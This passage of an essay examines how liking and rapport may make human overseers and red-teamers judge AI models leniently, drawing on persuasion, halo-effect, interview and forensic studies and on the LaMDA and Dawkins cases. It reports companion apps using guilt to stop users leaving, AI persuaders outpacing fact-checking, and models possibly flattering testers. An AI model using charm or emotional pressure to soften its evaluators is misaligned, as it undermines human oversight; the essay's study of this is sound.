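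People can also change their minds without liking the persuader any more than usual. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants liked a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements about as much as a control chatbot, and found the two about equally convincing.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied something much closer to a relationship than emojis and compliments. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding this pattern, called a *steering vector*, while the model is running makes it joke, express feelings and take an interest in the person. Subtracting it makes the model cold and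 formal. The researchers could set the strength, and they used five versions from −1 (coldest) to +1 (friendliest).

They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of these versions for four weeks and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. Some people discussed personal matters and others debated UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

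The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones over the four weeks, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Model seems more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Model is engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Model is likeable | +5.4 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
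| Model is helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

The last row is the most interesting for oversight. People didn't rate the friendlier versions as more helpful, as we would expect if liking a model made them rate everything about it more highly. So these people could apparently like a model without overrating its usefulness.

But the researchers didn't plant errors for people to find. If steering made the friendlier versions less accurate, as warmth training can, people could have been somewhat lenient in rating them equally.

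The small increase in reliance is the result closest to Cialdini's principle. But the reliance measure combines acting on the model's advice and using its information with wanting to discuss problems with it, so it doesn't measure compliance alone. The increase was also barely statistically significant.

People's liking and attachment peaked at a friendliness dose of about 0.5, and the friendliest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

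The appeal of friendliness also faded. People found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet their sadness about the conversations ending grew over the month, and grew faster with the friendlier versions. An overseer who no longer finds a model charming might therefore still be attached to it.

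At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their model, even though it took extra time. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to a model only once, but Kirk and colleagues hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or short study. On average, the friendlier versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, and they had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Letting the model remember earlier conversations didn't make it more appealing.

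A shorter trial measured whether people followed advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People felt closer to the model with each session, considered it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. This happened whether or not the model knew anything about them.

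We would expect this if closeness led to compliance, but people might also have followed the advice because earlier advice had worked. After the last session, an AI suggested uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. Since everyone had already spent five days with a model, the task can't show whether that time had made them less critical.

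### Emotional appeals at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly with each companion and then said it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion tried to keep GPT-4o from leaving, for instance with guilt ("You're leaving already?") or by hinting that it had something more to reveal.

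The researchers then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Most people do very little then, so even a few extra messages would be a large multiple.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app. So a model can use emotion to change someone's behaviour while becoming less likeable. The same tactics might keep a red-teamer in a conversation longer, but an irritated red-teamer could well be stricter.

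### From a voter's opinion to an examiner's finding

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, and many were giving opinions on questions with no agreed answer. Trained examiners differ from them in several ways, but not all of these differences protect against bias.

Knowing more about an issue probably helps people resist persuasion a little. In the contest with human experts, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But knowing about AI may not help. In the flood experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI trusted the assistant's competence less, yet were more likely to follow it.

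Ordinary people were also very bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly people felt it had lied or made things up. An auditor with time to check sources should do better. But the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, so it could produce claims faster than anyone could check them.

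Red-teamers also know that a model may try to mislead them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short warning that language models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Among 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the effect of political persuasion by about 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take, in addition to the warning, made no clear further difference.

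Warnings may do less when the argument is about facts. When Costello and colleagues told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A warning about one-sided arguments also isn't a warning about charm, and even if it halves an effect, the remaining half can still change a borderline verdict.

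None of the participants had to defend a new opinion to a colleague, whereas an auditor signs a report that others may check. This accountability should make auditors more careful about accepting a model's excuses, but it could also make them reluctant to report faults they can't prove, which would look just like leniency.

Reporting a finding is an action, and what changes people's opinions may not change their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour such as signing petitions. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, it found that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations dense with information are less effective at getting people to act. Liking could therefore matter more when an overseer decides what to report.

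Persuasion from a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect red-teaming scores, because red-teamers often score a conversation as soon as it ends. The persuaders and listeners in the study were also strangers, and the researchers note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. That may also apply to a red-teamer who has worked with one model for months and is no longer quite a stranger to it.

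Persuasion experiments could also miss the leniency that Cialdini's principle predicts. A red-teamer might remain convinced that the pesticide answer is dangerous but still rate it a 2 instead of a 4 because the model was friendly.

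## Liking and leniency among human interviewers, appraisers and forensic examiners

Psychologists have studied this kind of leniency for about a century, mostly in people who judge other people. In 1920 Edward Thorndike named the *halo effect*, in which an overall impression of someone influences judgements of their particular qualities. Later research covers managers, recruiters and forensic examiners, whose judgements can affect people's jobs and court cases. It is only suggestive about people who oversee AI, because a model differs from an employee or a defendant in relevant ways.

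### One lecturer, two manners

*The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the best-known experiment on the halo effect and distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, people who like someone assume that the qualities they haven't seen are good too. For example, a red-teamer might assume that a kind model wouldn't help a stalker, and so never check. In the strong form, liking changes how people judge qualities they can see. A red-teamer might read the model's advice to a stalker and find it less harmful because the model is kind.

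They tested for the strong form by showing 118 University of Michigan students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor with a noticeable accent. In the warm version, he said he enjoyed class discussion. In the cold version, he said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't otherwise trust students to do the reading.

Students liked the warm version far more than the cold one, rating it 5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of those who saw the warm version found his looks and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students who saw the warm version were about evenly split on his accent, but the great majority of those who saw the cold version found it irritating.

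The researchers also checked whether he had simply acted differently in the warm version, for example by smiling more. They showed both interviews with the sound off to 34 other students, who rated his looks and mannerisms almost the same in each. This test couldn't check the accent, and with only 34 students it could have missed a modest difference.

The students didn't realize that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most of those asked about it said it hadn't. The researchers asked other students whether those ratings had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, so they apparently had cause and effect backwards. One student insisted that she had judged his appearance before he started talking and hadn't changed her mind. Hearing about the halo effect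 afterwards didn't bother the students much, probably because each assumed that it applied to the others.

In a companion paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. If so, a company can't find out by asking its auditors whether charm has swayed them. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that rules on blind review and conflicts of interest shouldn't only guard against corrupt people, because even honest people can be wrong when they say their judgement is independent.

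The experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to oversight. There is no correct answer to whether an accent is appealing, so the ratings didn't test whether students would miss an error. The instructor also said different things in the two interviews, so students were reacting to his views on teaching as well as to his manner.

*When You're Hot, You're Hot!* avoids the second weakness because the researchers changed only what students had heard about a lecturer beforehand. Students who believed he was warm judged him a more effective teacher than those who believed he was cold. A model's reputation for kindness might influence an overseer in the same way before the first message.

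In an experiment by Landy and Sigall, described by Nisbett and Wilson, people judged a piece of work, which is closer to what a rater does. Male students gave an essay higher marks when they thought an attractive woman had written it than when they thought an unattractive woman had, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor. Attractiveness isn't the same as warmth, but that pattern would be a problem in overseers because their job is to catch poor work.

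### Whether liking distorts ratings or good work earns it

Outside the laboratory, managers tend to give higher ratings to employees they like. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between rater liking and performance ratings* (Sutton, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) found that the relationship was strong. An earlier review, *The role of interpersonal affective regard in supervisory performance ratings* (Lefkowitz, 2000), found that liking often went with less accurate ratings and reluctance to punish poor performance.

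Lefkowitz also complained that most researchers had assumed this was bias. An innocent explanation is that managers like people who do good work. Someone may grow fond of a colleague who always fixes the server before anyone else wakes up, and that fondness reflects the quality of the colleague's work. Similarly, a red-teamer might like a model because it has refused every dangerous request for a month.

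The obvious way to separate the two explanations is to measure performance independently and see whether liking still predicts ratings. But this is harder than it sounds. Suppose that in some invented office there is no bias at all, and liking and ratings are related only because both reflect how well people really work. Each has a correlation of 0.7 with real performance, so they correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. Researchers can't observe real performance directly, so they give everyone a skills test that correlates with it at 0.6. Liking and ratings then each correlate with the test at 0.42. After adjusting for the test, the correlation that remains between liking and ratings is

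(0.49 − 0.42²) / (1 − 0.42²) ≈ 0.38.

That looks like a substantial bias, but all of it comes from the imperfect test.

In *Effects of Ratee Task Performance and Interpersonal Factors*, Borman, White and Dorsey (1995) found that liking had little effect on supervisors' ratings of several hundred US Army soldiers in their first tour. Separate scores for ability, job knowledge and technical proficiency explained 13% of the variation in the ratings. Adding personal qualities and relationships raised the figure to 28%. Among these personal factors, dependability mattered most, while friendliness and likability contributed little.

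This is probably the best evidence that liking doesn't have to distort ratings, but it isn't conclusive, because dependability was partly a matter of opinion too. If people see a likeable soldier as more dependable than he is, as the halo effect predicts, some of the effect of liking will appear in the analysis as an effect of dependability. Soldiers also have to rely on one another, so their supervisors may care less about charm than managers in an office do.

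Researchers can also assign liking at random. *The effect of affect in performance appraisal* reports experiments in which people read descriptions of fictional instructors. These gave examples of each instructor's teaching, along with traits that made the instructor likeable or unlikeable but had little to do with teaching. The experiments measured *differential accuracy*, roughly how well a rater picks out which instructor is better at which part of the job.

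In the first experiment, with 288 people, the instructor's likeability affected ratings only in combination with how good the instructor was and whether the rater was a man or a woman. In the second, likeability affected ratings, again in combination with performance, only when people read about the instructor before seeing the rating form. If they saw the form first, their ratings were more accurate and liking made no clear difference. Perhaps people who know what they are looking for pay more attention to the evidence and rely less on a general impression.

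But differential accuracy does not measure leniency that raises every mark equally, so the experiments could have missed it. Raters can also judge fictional instructors described in a few paragraphs more dispassionately than people they know personally.

The dispute should be easier to settle for AI, because a developer can vary a model's friendliness and see how its ratings change, which an employer can't do with an employee. Kirk and colleagues varied friendliness using steering vectors. The developer can also check whether the change has made the model's answers worse.

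### Small talk before a job interview

Job interviews also offer a way to separate a candidate's merit from an interviewer's taste, because several interviewers can judge the same candidate. If one likes the candidate for good reasons, the others should notice some of the same qualities.

*Initial evaluations in the interview* (2010) studied the few minutes of small talk before the formal questions. Candidates who made a better impression in those minutes got higher interview scores (correlation of 0.42) and more internship offers (0.22). Interviewers' early impressions of competence also predicted other interviewers' scores, including those of one who had skipped the small talk. How much interviewers liked a candidate, or felt the candidate was similar to them, did not significantly predict other interviewers' scores.

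So the impression of competence seems to have reflected something about the candidate, while liking depended more on the particular pairing of candidate and interviewer. For AI oversight, this suggests that two red-teamers who independently judge a model to be careful may have noticed something real about it, but one red-teamer's fondness for the model probably isn't evidence about the model.

Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016), in *Initial impressions*, studied how small talk affects scores for later answers. Their 163 mock interviews with accountancy students each began with small talk, followed by 12 standard questions. Experts then watched recordings of only the question portion, according to Fradera (2016), in *Psychologists have looked into the importance of the pre-interview chitchat*. Students who had made a good first impression tended to get higher scores from the interviewers than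 the experts' scores would have predicted. The experts were in much the same position as a second reader who sees a model's answers without the friendly chat that came before.

The effect was strongest on the early questions and faded as the interview went on. But scores are usually averaged, so an early boost can still change the result. If a pleasant chat adds half a point to each of the first four answers, it raises the average across all 12 answers by about 0.17 points, which is enough for a borderline candidate to pass.

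Some of the influence was legitimate. Interviewers' first impressions also correlated with the experts' scores, so the small talk did help predict how well the candidate would answer. Removing all of its influence would lose some information along with the bias. The researchers suggested starting with a few questions that don't count, so that the first impression has time to wear off. A red team could likewise leave the first several exchanges unscored, though this might work less well with a chatbot that pays a new compliment in every message.

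In *First Impressions at Work*, Yang, Swider and colleagues combined 204 samples from 145 studies. They found that people tend to form one broad impression of a person instead of separate views of their warmth and competence, as the halo effect predicts. How someone communicated influenced that impression more consistently than what they said or had written on their résumé. First impressions can also last. Flanagan (2026) reports in *Structured Interviews Are Not The Safeguard You Think They Are* that the correlation between people's first impression and their impression at least a month later was 0.51.

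However, the meta-analysis can't show that first impressions caused later outcomes, as the University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) acknowledges. Someone may seem capable in both the first minute and the fifth week because they are capable.

Conversation can also mislead people who don't particularly like the person they are talking to. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, found that people made worse predictions about others with an interview than without one. They attributed this to *sensemaking*, the ability to find a coherent story in almost anything an interviewee says, and *dilution*, the tendency for irrelevant information to weaken the influence of useful information.

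Some of the interviews were "random", meaning the answers carried no valid information. People still formed confident impressions from these, and would rather have had a random interview than none. Those who only watched a random interview were about as prone to read meaning into it as those who conducted one.

Auditors who chat with a model to "get a feel" for it may likewise become more confident in their verdict and less accurate, whether or not they enjoy the chat. Reading transcripts instead may not avoid the problem, since a reader can invent a coherent character for a model as easily as a tester can. Dana and colleagues recommend leaving unstructured interviews out of screening decisions. That advice goes too far for red-teaming, where the conversation is often the only way to produce the fault, but it makes sense for informal chats that aren't designed to test anything.

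### Leniency out of concern for the person rated

Judges may also be lenient because a low mark would hurt someone. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, help separate this motive from ordinary mistakes by giving an AI grader the same task as human raters.

The human ratings came from an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka. Workers on Mechanical Turk typed out text from hard-to-read images, ten on each of ten pages. A supervisor saw how many images a worker had got right on one random page, along with the results of workers in general, and estimated the worker's overall score from 0 to 100. Some supervisors also learned that their rating would set the worker's pay, at $1 plus 2 cents per rating point.

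Supervisors gave ratings 9.7 points higher for the same displayed result when money was at stake. The increase was worth about 19 cents to each worker. The supervisors didn't talk to the workers or observe their manner, so this leniency didn't need rapport.

It was also leniency in the strict sense, because supervisors seem to have used the evidence in much the same way with the bonus as without it, and then added a bit to the rating when there was a bonus. Each extra percentage point on the observed page raised the rating by about 0.60 points without the bonus and about 0.53 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

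Rilke and Sliwka gave the same information to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The bonus changed its ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Its ratings were also closer than the humans' to the workers' true scores, by 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 points with it.

The gap without a bonus roughly measures how badly people used the information, since they had little reason to be kind. The extra 3.7 points roughly measure the error that concern for the worker added, though the evidence for this increase is weak (significant only at the 10% level). In this task, then, poor use of the information reduced accuracy more than kindness did, so a company that worried only about its overseers' feelings could overlook the larger problem.

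A rater with no concern for the person rated can still be lenient. When Rilke and Sliwka asked the same AI to sort the chief executives of America's S&P 500 companies into fifths by performance, it put only 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth. They suspect it learned this from human writing, in which people seldom give anyone the lowest mark. When the AI rated five executives at once, the figure rose only to 0.8%.

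The typing task had a right answer and a known spread of scores, while the task of rating executives had neither. Judging the harm in a chatbot's reply is probably more like rating executives than counting correctly typed words, so an AI grader may be lenient about harm without caring what happens to the model.

People who rate a model have less reason for this kind of concern than people who rate a worker, because a chatbot has no wages to lose. But a serious finding can delay a product that colleagues have spent a year building. An overseer who knows those colleagues might soften a finding for their sake, even if the overseer feels nothing for the model.

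### The forensic examiner's dilemma

Forensic examiners, the psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for courts and parole boards, are probably the closest human parallel to red-teamers. An examiner might need a prisoner to talk frankly about how he treated a former girlfriend, and then have to report how dangerous he is. The prisoner may talk more if he feels at ease. But he may also have every reason to make a good impression, and the examiner isn't there to help him.

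Forensic examiners have argued about whether to show empathy since at least 1993, when the legal scholar Daniel Shuman objected to examiners who show understanding through nods and remarks such as "That's understandable." Shuman thought this was unfair because it implies a therapist's loyalty. Critics also worry that it could lead people to reveal things that damage their case. Vera, Boccaccini and colleagues call this behavior *expressive empathy* and distinguish it from *receptive empathy*, the private effort to see things as the other person does. Receptive empathy worries critics less.

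Palo Alto University's *Challenging longstanding assumptions about evaluator empathy in forensic evaluations* describes a 2019 experiment that tested the critics' concern. Four doctoral students interviewed 94 men to assess them for psychopathic traits. None of the men was in a real legal case. Each student used expressive empathy in some interviews and avoided it in others. The table gives the differences between the two kinds of interview, measured in standard deviations.

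| Outcome | Effect of expressing empathy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewee's admissions of misbehaviour | 0.17 | −0.24 to 0.57 |
| Evaluator's rating of psychopathic traits | −0.52 | −0.93 to −0.11 |
| Evaluator's rating of conscientiousness | 0.72 | 0.30 to 1.13 |
| Evaluator's rating of how much he was managing his image | −0.54 | −0.95 to −0.13 |

The evaluators saw the men they had been kind to as less psychopathic, more conscientious and more honest, but those men didn't clearly admit to more. An effect of 0.52 means the average man in the empathic interviews seemed less psychopathic than about 70% of the men in the other interviews.

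Vera and colleagues suggest that expressing empathy may have led the evaluators to feel more of the receptive kind than they intended. They also wonder whether this helps explain why examiners hired by the defence tend to view defendants more favourably than those hired by the prosecution.

The evaluators supplied the warmth themselves, which is disturbing for red-teaming. Testers sometimes befriend a model on purpose, because a long, friendly conversation might get it to say things that a blunt request wouldn't. A tester who spends an hour pretending to be a model's grateful friend may end up scoring it more kindly, even if the model shows no warmth.

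The experiment used only four evaluators, all of them trainees, and the researchers note that experienced examiners might understand better how their own style affects them. The evaluators had no case records to compare with what the men told them. The men may also have been more pleasant to sympathetic evaluators, in which case the evaluators were partly responding to real behaviour. The experiment doesn't establish which set of ratings was more accurate, so empathy may have made the evaluators too lenient, or a deliberately cold manner may have made them too harsh.

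Still, the study tested trainees whose job will be to judge people who may be deceiving them, and it found moderate effects on three separate ratings. It is better evidence that rapport biases raters than anything from job interviews or appraisals, where the people who got higher marks may have deserved them.

### What rapport can bring out

Rapport can make examiners lenient, but its defenders say there is reason to keep it because it also gets people to talk. *Evaluator Empathy in Psychopathy Interviews* summarises their argument that empathy, within limits, conveys professionalism and respect and so may help an examiner win a defendant's cooperation.

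Police interviewing has a similar tradition. *Effects of Empathy and Question Types on Suspects' Provision of Information* describes the *cognitive interview*, which emphasises building rapport and asking suitable questions. The cognitive interview produced significantly more relevant information than a five-step protocol from a US law enforcement training centre. But it combines rapport with particular kinds of question, so the comparison can't show how much rapport contributed.

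Vera and colleagues' result isn't strong evidence against the defenders. Their interval for admissions reaches 0.57, so empathy could have a moderate effect on what people reveal. Volunteers also have much less to hide than suspects do, so they need less coaxing.

Companies could try to keep the information and avoid the leniency by having one person conduct the interview and another judge it. Palacios, Sin and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this in a conference poster. They had 127 people commit a mock crime and then face an interviewer who either showed empathy or didn't. Another 212 people observed the interviews and judged whether the interviewee was lying. The observers were most accurate when the interviewer had shown empathy and used an information-gathering style. The researchers suggest that showing empathy might distract the interviewers themselves.

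If that is right, rapport helps expose a liar, but the person who builds it isn't in the best position to notice the lie. Rathi and colleagues found the opposite for conversations with GPT-4, where interrogators were better than later readers at telling the machine from a person. However, their interrogators only had to ask probing questions, without also keeping up a sympathetic manner.

### A model that can start again

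Some of the reasons people are lenient with each other don't apply to a model. A manager who gives a harsh appraisal has to keep working with the employee, but a model in a new conversation usually has no memory of the last one. A parole examiner may worry about sending someone back to prison for years on a doubtful judgement, whereas a red-teamer who scores a reply too harshly may waste an engineer's afternoon or delay a release.

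The bigger difference is that a developer can run the same interview again. An examiner who has been sympathetic to a prisoner can't find out what the prisoner would have said to a colder examiner, because the prisoner now remembers the sympathetic one. This is why Vera and colleagues had to compare different groups of men. With a model, one tester can ask questions in a friendly way while another puts the same questions flatly to an identical copy. A developer can also save a conversation at its twentieth message and continue it once in a friendly way and once flatly, which would show whether the friendliness drew out anything that a plain request wouldn't have.

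This makes it much easier to find out whether rapport is worth having. If a blunt request produces the same dangerous answer as an hour of friendly talk, the friendly talk is unnecessary. If only the friendly conversation works, a judge who took no part in it can assess the transcript. Models' answers vary between runs, so a tester would need to repeat each version several times before concluding that the manner made a difference.

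Starting again also helps with the dispute over whether liking is earned. A manager's fondness for an employee may rest on years of good work that nobody recorded, but when an overseer says a model has always been reliable, someone can rerun the old tasks and check.

The model starts each conversation afresh, but the tester remembers earlier ones and brings any liking that has built up into the next. Relationships with employees and prisoners change on both sides, and a falling-out can end them. A model that is just as warm the day after a tester treats it badly may be unusually easy to stay fond of.

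## Reports from insiders and from deployed systems

A few people have publicly described growing fond of a model or finding it hard to test one. Such accounts can show that these reactions occur but not how common they are, because newspapers don't write about engineers whose tests were uneventful. They are also weak evidence about causes, since nobody knows how the same person would have responded to a colder version of the same system.

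### The engineer who spoke up for LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to the company's chatbot system LaMDA as part of his job. He had signed up to test whether it used discriminatory language or hate speech, according to *The Google engineer who thinks the company...*, a June 2022 Washington Post story. During a conversation about religion, LaMDA began talking about its rights and personhood, and Lemoine pressed further. In another exchange, it changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He told the newspaper that if he hadn't known LaMDA was a computer program, he would have taken it for a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics.

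Lemoine and a collaborator then gave Google what they considered evidence that LaMDA was sentient. In a post quoted by SCIFI.radio, Lemoine wrote that for six months it had been "incredibly consistent" about what it wanted and what it believed its rights were. Its requests included being acknowledged as a Google employee and, according to the Prindle Institute (2022), being asked for consent before researchers experimented on it. A right to withhold consent would let a model refuse tests it was likely to fail.

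The transcript that Lemoine published, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, is weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." But chatbots tend to agree with people. If, to use invented numbers, a sentient chatbot would say yes to this question 95% of the time and a non-sentient one 90% of the time, a yes would raise the odds of sentience by only about 6% (0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06). Lemoine would have learned more by also starting a new conversation and telling LaMDA he assumed it wanted people to know it *wasn't* sentient. Six months of consistent answers add little evidence if the same person keeps raising the same subject.

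Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said it made no sense to anthropomorphise today's conversational models, "which are not sentient". Google also said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and nobody else had claimed it seemed alive (Michigan Public, 2022). Lemoine said a vice president had laughed at him when he asked whether LaMDA had a soul. Google fired Lemoine that summer (Mollman, 2023, *A.I. needs 'a new space in our world,' says fired Google engineer*).

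Google's "hundreds" of people who talked to LaMDA is the closest any of these cases comes to a denominator. It suggests that fewer than 1% of those people came to Lemoine's conclusion and said so. But an engineer could like a chatbot enough to judge it leniently without thinking it was alive, and that percentage would not include them.

It's also unclear how much rapport contributed to Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. In 2023 he wrote that Microsoft's Bing chatbot "might be sentient", though he had never tested it and was relying on conversations other people had posted online, according to Fortune (2023). So he could reach that conclusion without a personal bond, though his months with LaMDA may have made him readier to. LaMDA appears in YES! Magazine's *How Do We Meet the AI Moment?* (2023) as an "alien intelligence" or a "hive mind", so he didn't simply mistake it for a human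 being.

Lemoine had signed up to check whether LaMDA produced hate speech. That is a separate question from whether it was a person, so the dispute over its personhood doesn't show that he was lenient in his testing. But he did go from examining LaMDA to arguing on its behalf, and it's hard to do both well at once.

### Dawkins and his two friends

In May 2026 Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist and one of the world's best-known sceptics, published two essays about his conversations with Claude.

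In the earlier piece, *When Dawkins met Claude*, Dawkins (2026) built a serious argument on Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that people could settle whether machines think by questioning one remotely and seeing if it could pass for human. Dawkins extended the test to consciousness and added that a longer, more searching interrogation should make a pass more convincing. He argued that people accepted the test while no machine could pass it, then changed the standard when machines could. Turing's first imagined challenge was a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. Claude wrote one in seconds, then others in Scots and Gaelic. Dawkins asked what would be enough if this wasn't.

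Dawkins also asked why natural selection made animals conscious at all if a machine can be this capable without consciousness. Consciousness might be a by-product that does nothing, like the whistle on a steam locomotive. Or perhaps pain has to be consciously felt, because an animal would ignore a painless warning if it wanted something, such as honey, badly enough. He also wondered whether the same abilities can arise either with or without consciousness, in which case Claude could have them without being conscious.

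Haggstrom, in *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, is sympathetic to Dawkins. He argues that we politely assume other people have minds, though nobody can prove it, and that Dawkins was extending the same courtesy to Claude. The biologist Jerry Coyne, a friend of Dawkins, disagreed in *Dawkins* (2026), on the blog Why Evolution Is True. He argued that consciousness requires sensations such as pain and joy, which a program surely lacks, and that writing good verse shows only intelligence. Claude learned from an enormous amount of human writing about inner life, so it could probably produce moving sentences on the subject whether or not it had an inner life itself.

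By November Dawkins was less sure. When Hoskin asked him in *Dawkins's leap of faith* if he still believed that Claude was conscious, he said "I don't know" and that he had "perhaps foolishly" stuck his neck out. But he still wanted to know what a future machine could do to prove it was conscious that Claude wasn't already doing. He had speculated 50 years earlier, in *The Selfish Gene*, that computers might become conscious, so his friendship with a chatbot can't be the whole reason for his view.

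Dawkins spent three days talking to an instance of Claude he named Claudia, then started a new conversation with another he called Claudius. In *When Claudia met Claudius* (2026), he wrote that he found it "extremely hard" not to treat them as genuine friends. Gleick's *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* quotes him as feeling "human discomfort" about trying their patience with too many questions. When he suspected that Claudia wasn't conscious, he didn't tell her, for fear of hurting her feelings.

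He may have been half joking, and he wasn't testing Claude for a living. But a red-teamer who felt this way would ask fewer questions and avoid unwelcome ones. None of the experiments described earlier measured whether warmth makes testers stop probing too soon, so this first-person account is some of the most direct evidence that it could.

Dawkins knew that chatbots flatter people, so he devised a sensible test. He asked one new Claude to agree that Donald Trump was the worst president in American history and another to agree that he was the best. Both gave similar, balanced answers. Dawkins then told two other Claudes, Claudia and Claudius, about these answers, and Claudia said she was embarrassed by the Claudes that gave them. In letters Dawkins passed between them, Claudia and Claudius both dismissed such balance as cowardice.

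The Claudes he didn't know passed his test, but he hadn't given it to the ones he had befriended over several days. Those Claudes took a bolder position and attributed it to honesty, though they could also have been adapting to him. To find out, he would have had to rewind each conversation and ask the opposite question at the same point.

The letters contain other warning signs. Claudius wrote that a delusion shared by a person and an AI requires a vulnerable human, and that Dawkins "was never that human". Claudia mentioned an automated reminder, visible to Dawkins, about long conversations and "calibration drift". Dawkins, who called Claude's training "the mothership", added a footnote saying he wasn't sure what this was about: "Perhaps the mothership getting bossy." Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning roughly halved the effect of political persuasion, but their participants got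 it before they met the AI. A warning may be much easier to dismiss once someone thinks of the AI as a friend.

Still, Dawkins's affection evidently didn't stop him from noticing plenty of Claude's faults and publishing them. Claudius led him through useless tests on a broken hearing aid, which a human specialist fixed at once. Neither Claudius nor Claudia could tell what time it was in Oxford. Claudia answered a joke question about the time on a distant star with an encyclopaedia entry. These errors were minor, though, and he described them as you might describe a friend's foibles.

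Mishra (2026) concludes in *Look What You Made Me Do* that if a chatbot can charm a sceptic like Dawkins, the rest of us have little protection. But one case is weak evidence about everyone else, and Dawkins is an expert on evolution rather than on language models. Lemoine's case is better evidence that knowledge doesn't rule out attachment, as is a much older one that Gleick retells. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary knew how it worked, but still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

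### What the work does to red-teamers

Some red-teamers feel sympathy for a model that has never been friendly to them. One, who attacks small open models, has described using software that keeps altering a prompt until the model produces a chosen harmful text. Partway through the search, the output is mostly gibberish. The red-teamer expected fragments of refusals but was surprised to find the words "stop" and "please" as well. Later, a bug in some training code caused outputs that looked like screaming.

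The red-teamer thought that models this small were almost certainly not conscious, but attacking them still felt bad and was distracting. The red-teamer carried on, thinking of the researchers who have to hurt mice to study pain, and also asked Claude whether it would mind such attacks. Claude wasn't entirely against them, but the red-teamer slightly discounted its opinion because it sounded like recycled human morality.

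Other people who discussed the case disagreed about it. Some suggested telling the model afterwards that the experiment was over and thanking it. Someone replied that this could backfire, because a model rereads the whole conversation with each new message, so an apology might put it through the ordeal again. Others doubted that the pleading meant anything, since attacks like these push a model far from the kind of text it was trained on. Readers also notice the repeated "please" and ignore "some", which repeated just as often. But one person argued that a model's small size isn't a good reason to rule out suffering, since many animals with small brains seem to suffer.

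The red-teamer's unease didn't depend on rapport, because there was no conversation to build it. A few words were enough to cause the unease, much as a robot's objection was enough to make people hesitate to switch it off. The red-teamer kept attacking models despite feeling bad about it.

Most published accounts of red-teaming concern a different kind of distress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe that red-teaming "takes a deep emotional toll" and that they expected to remember one violent image for far too long. In earlier research reviewed in the paper, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and *moral injury*, the shame that can come from doing or witnessing something that violates one's values.

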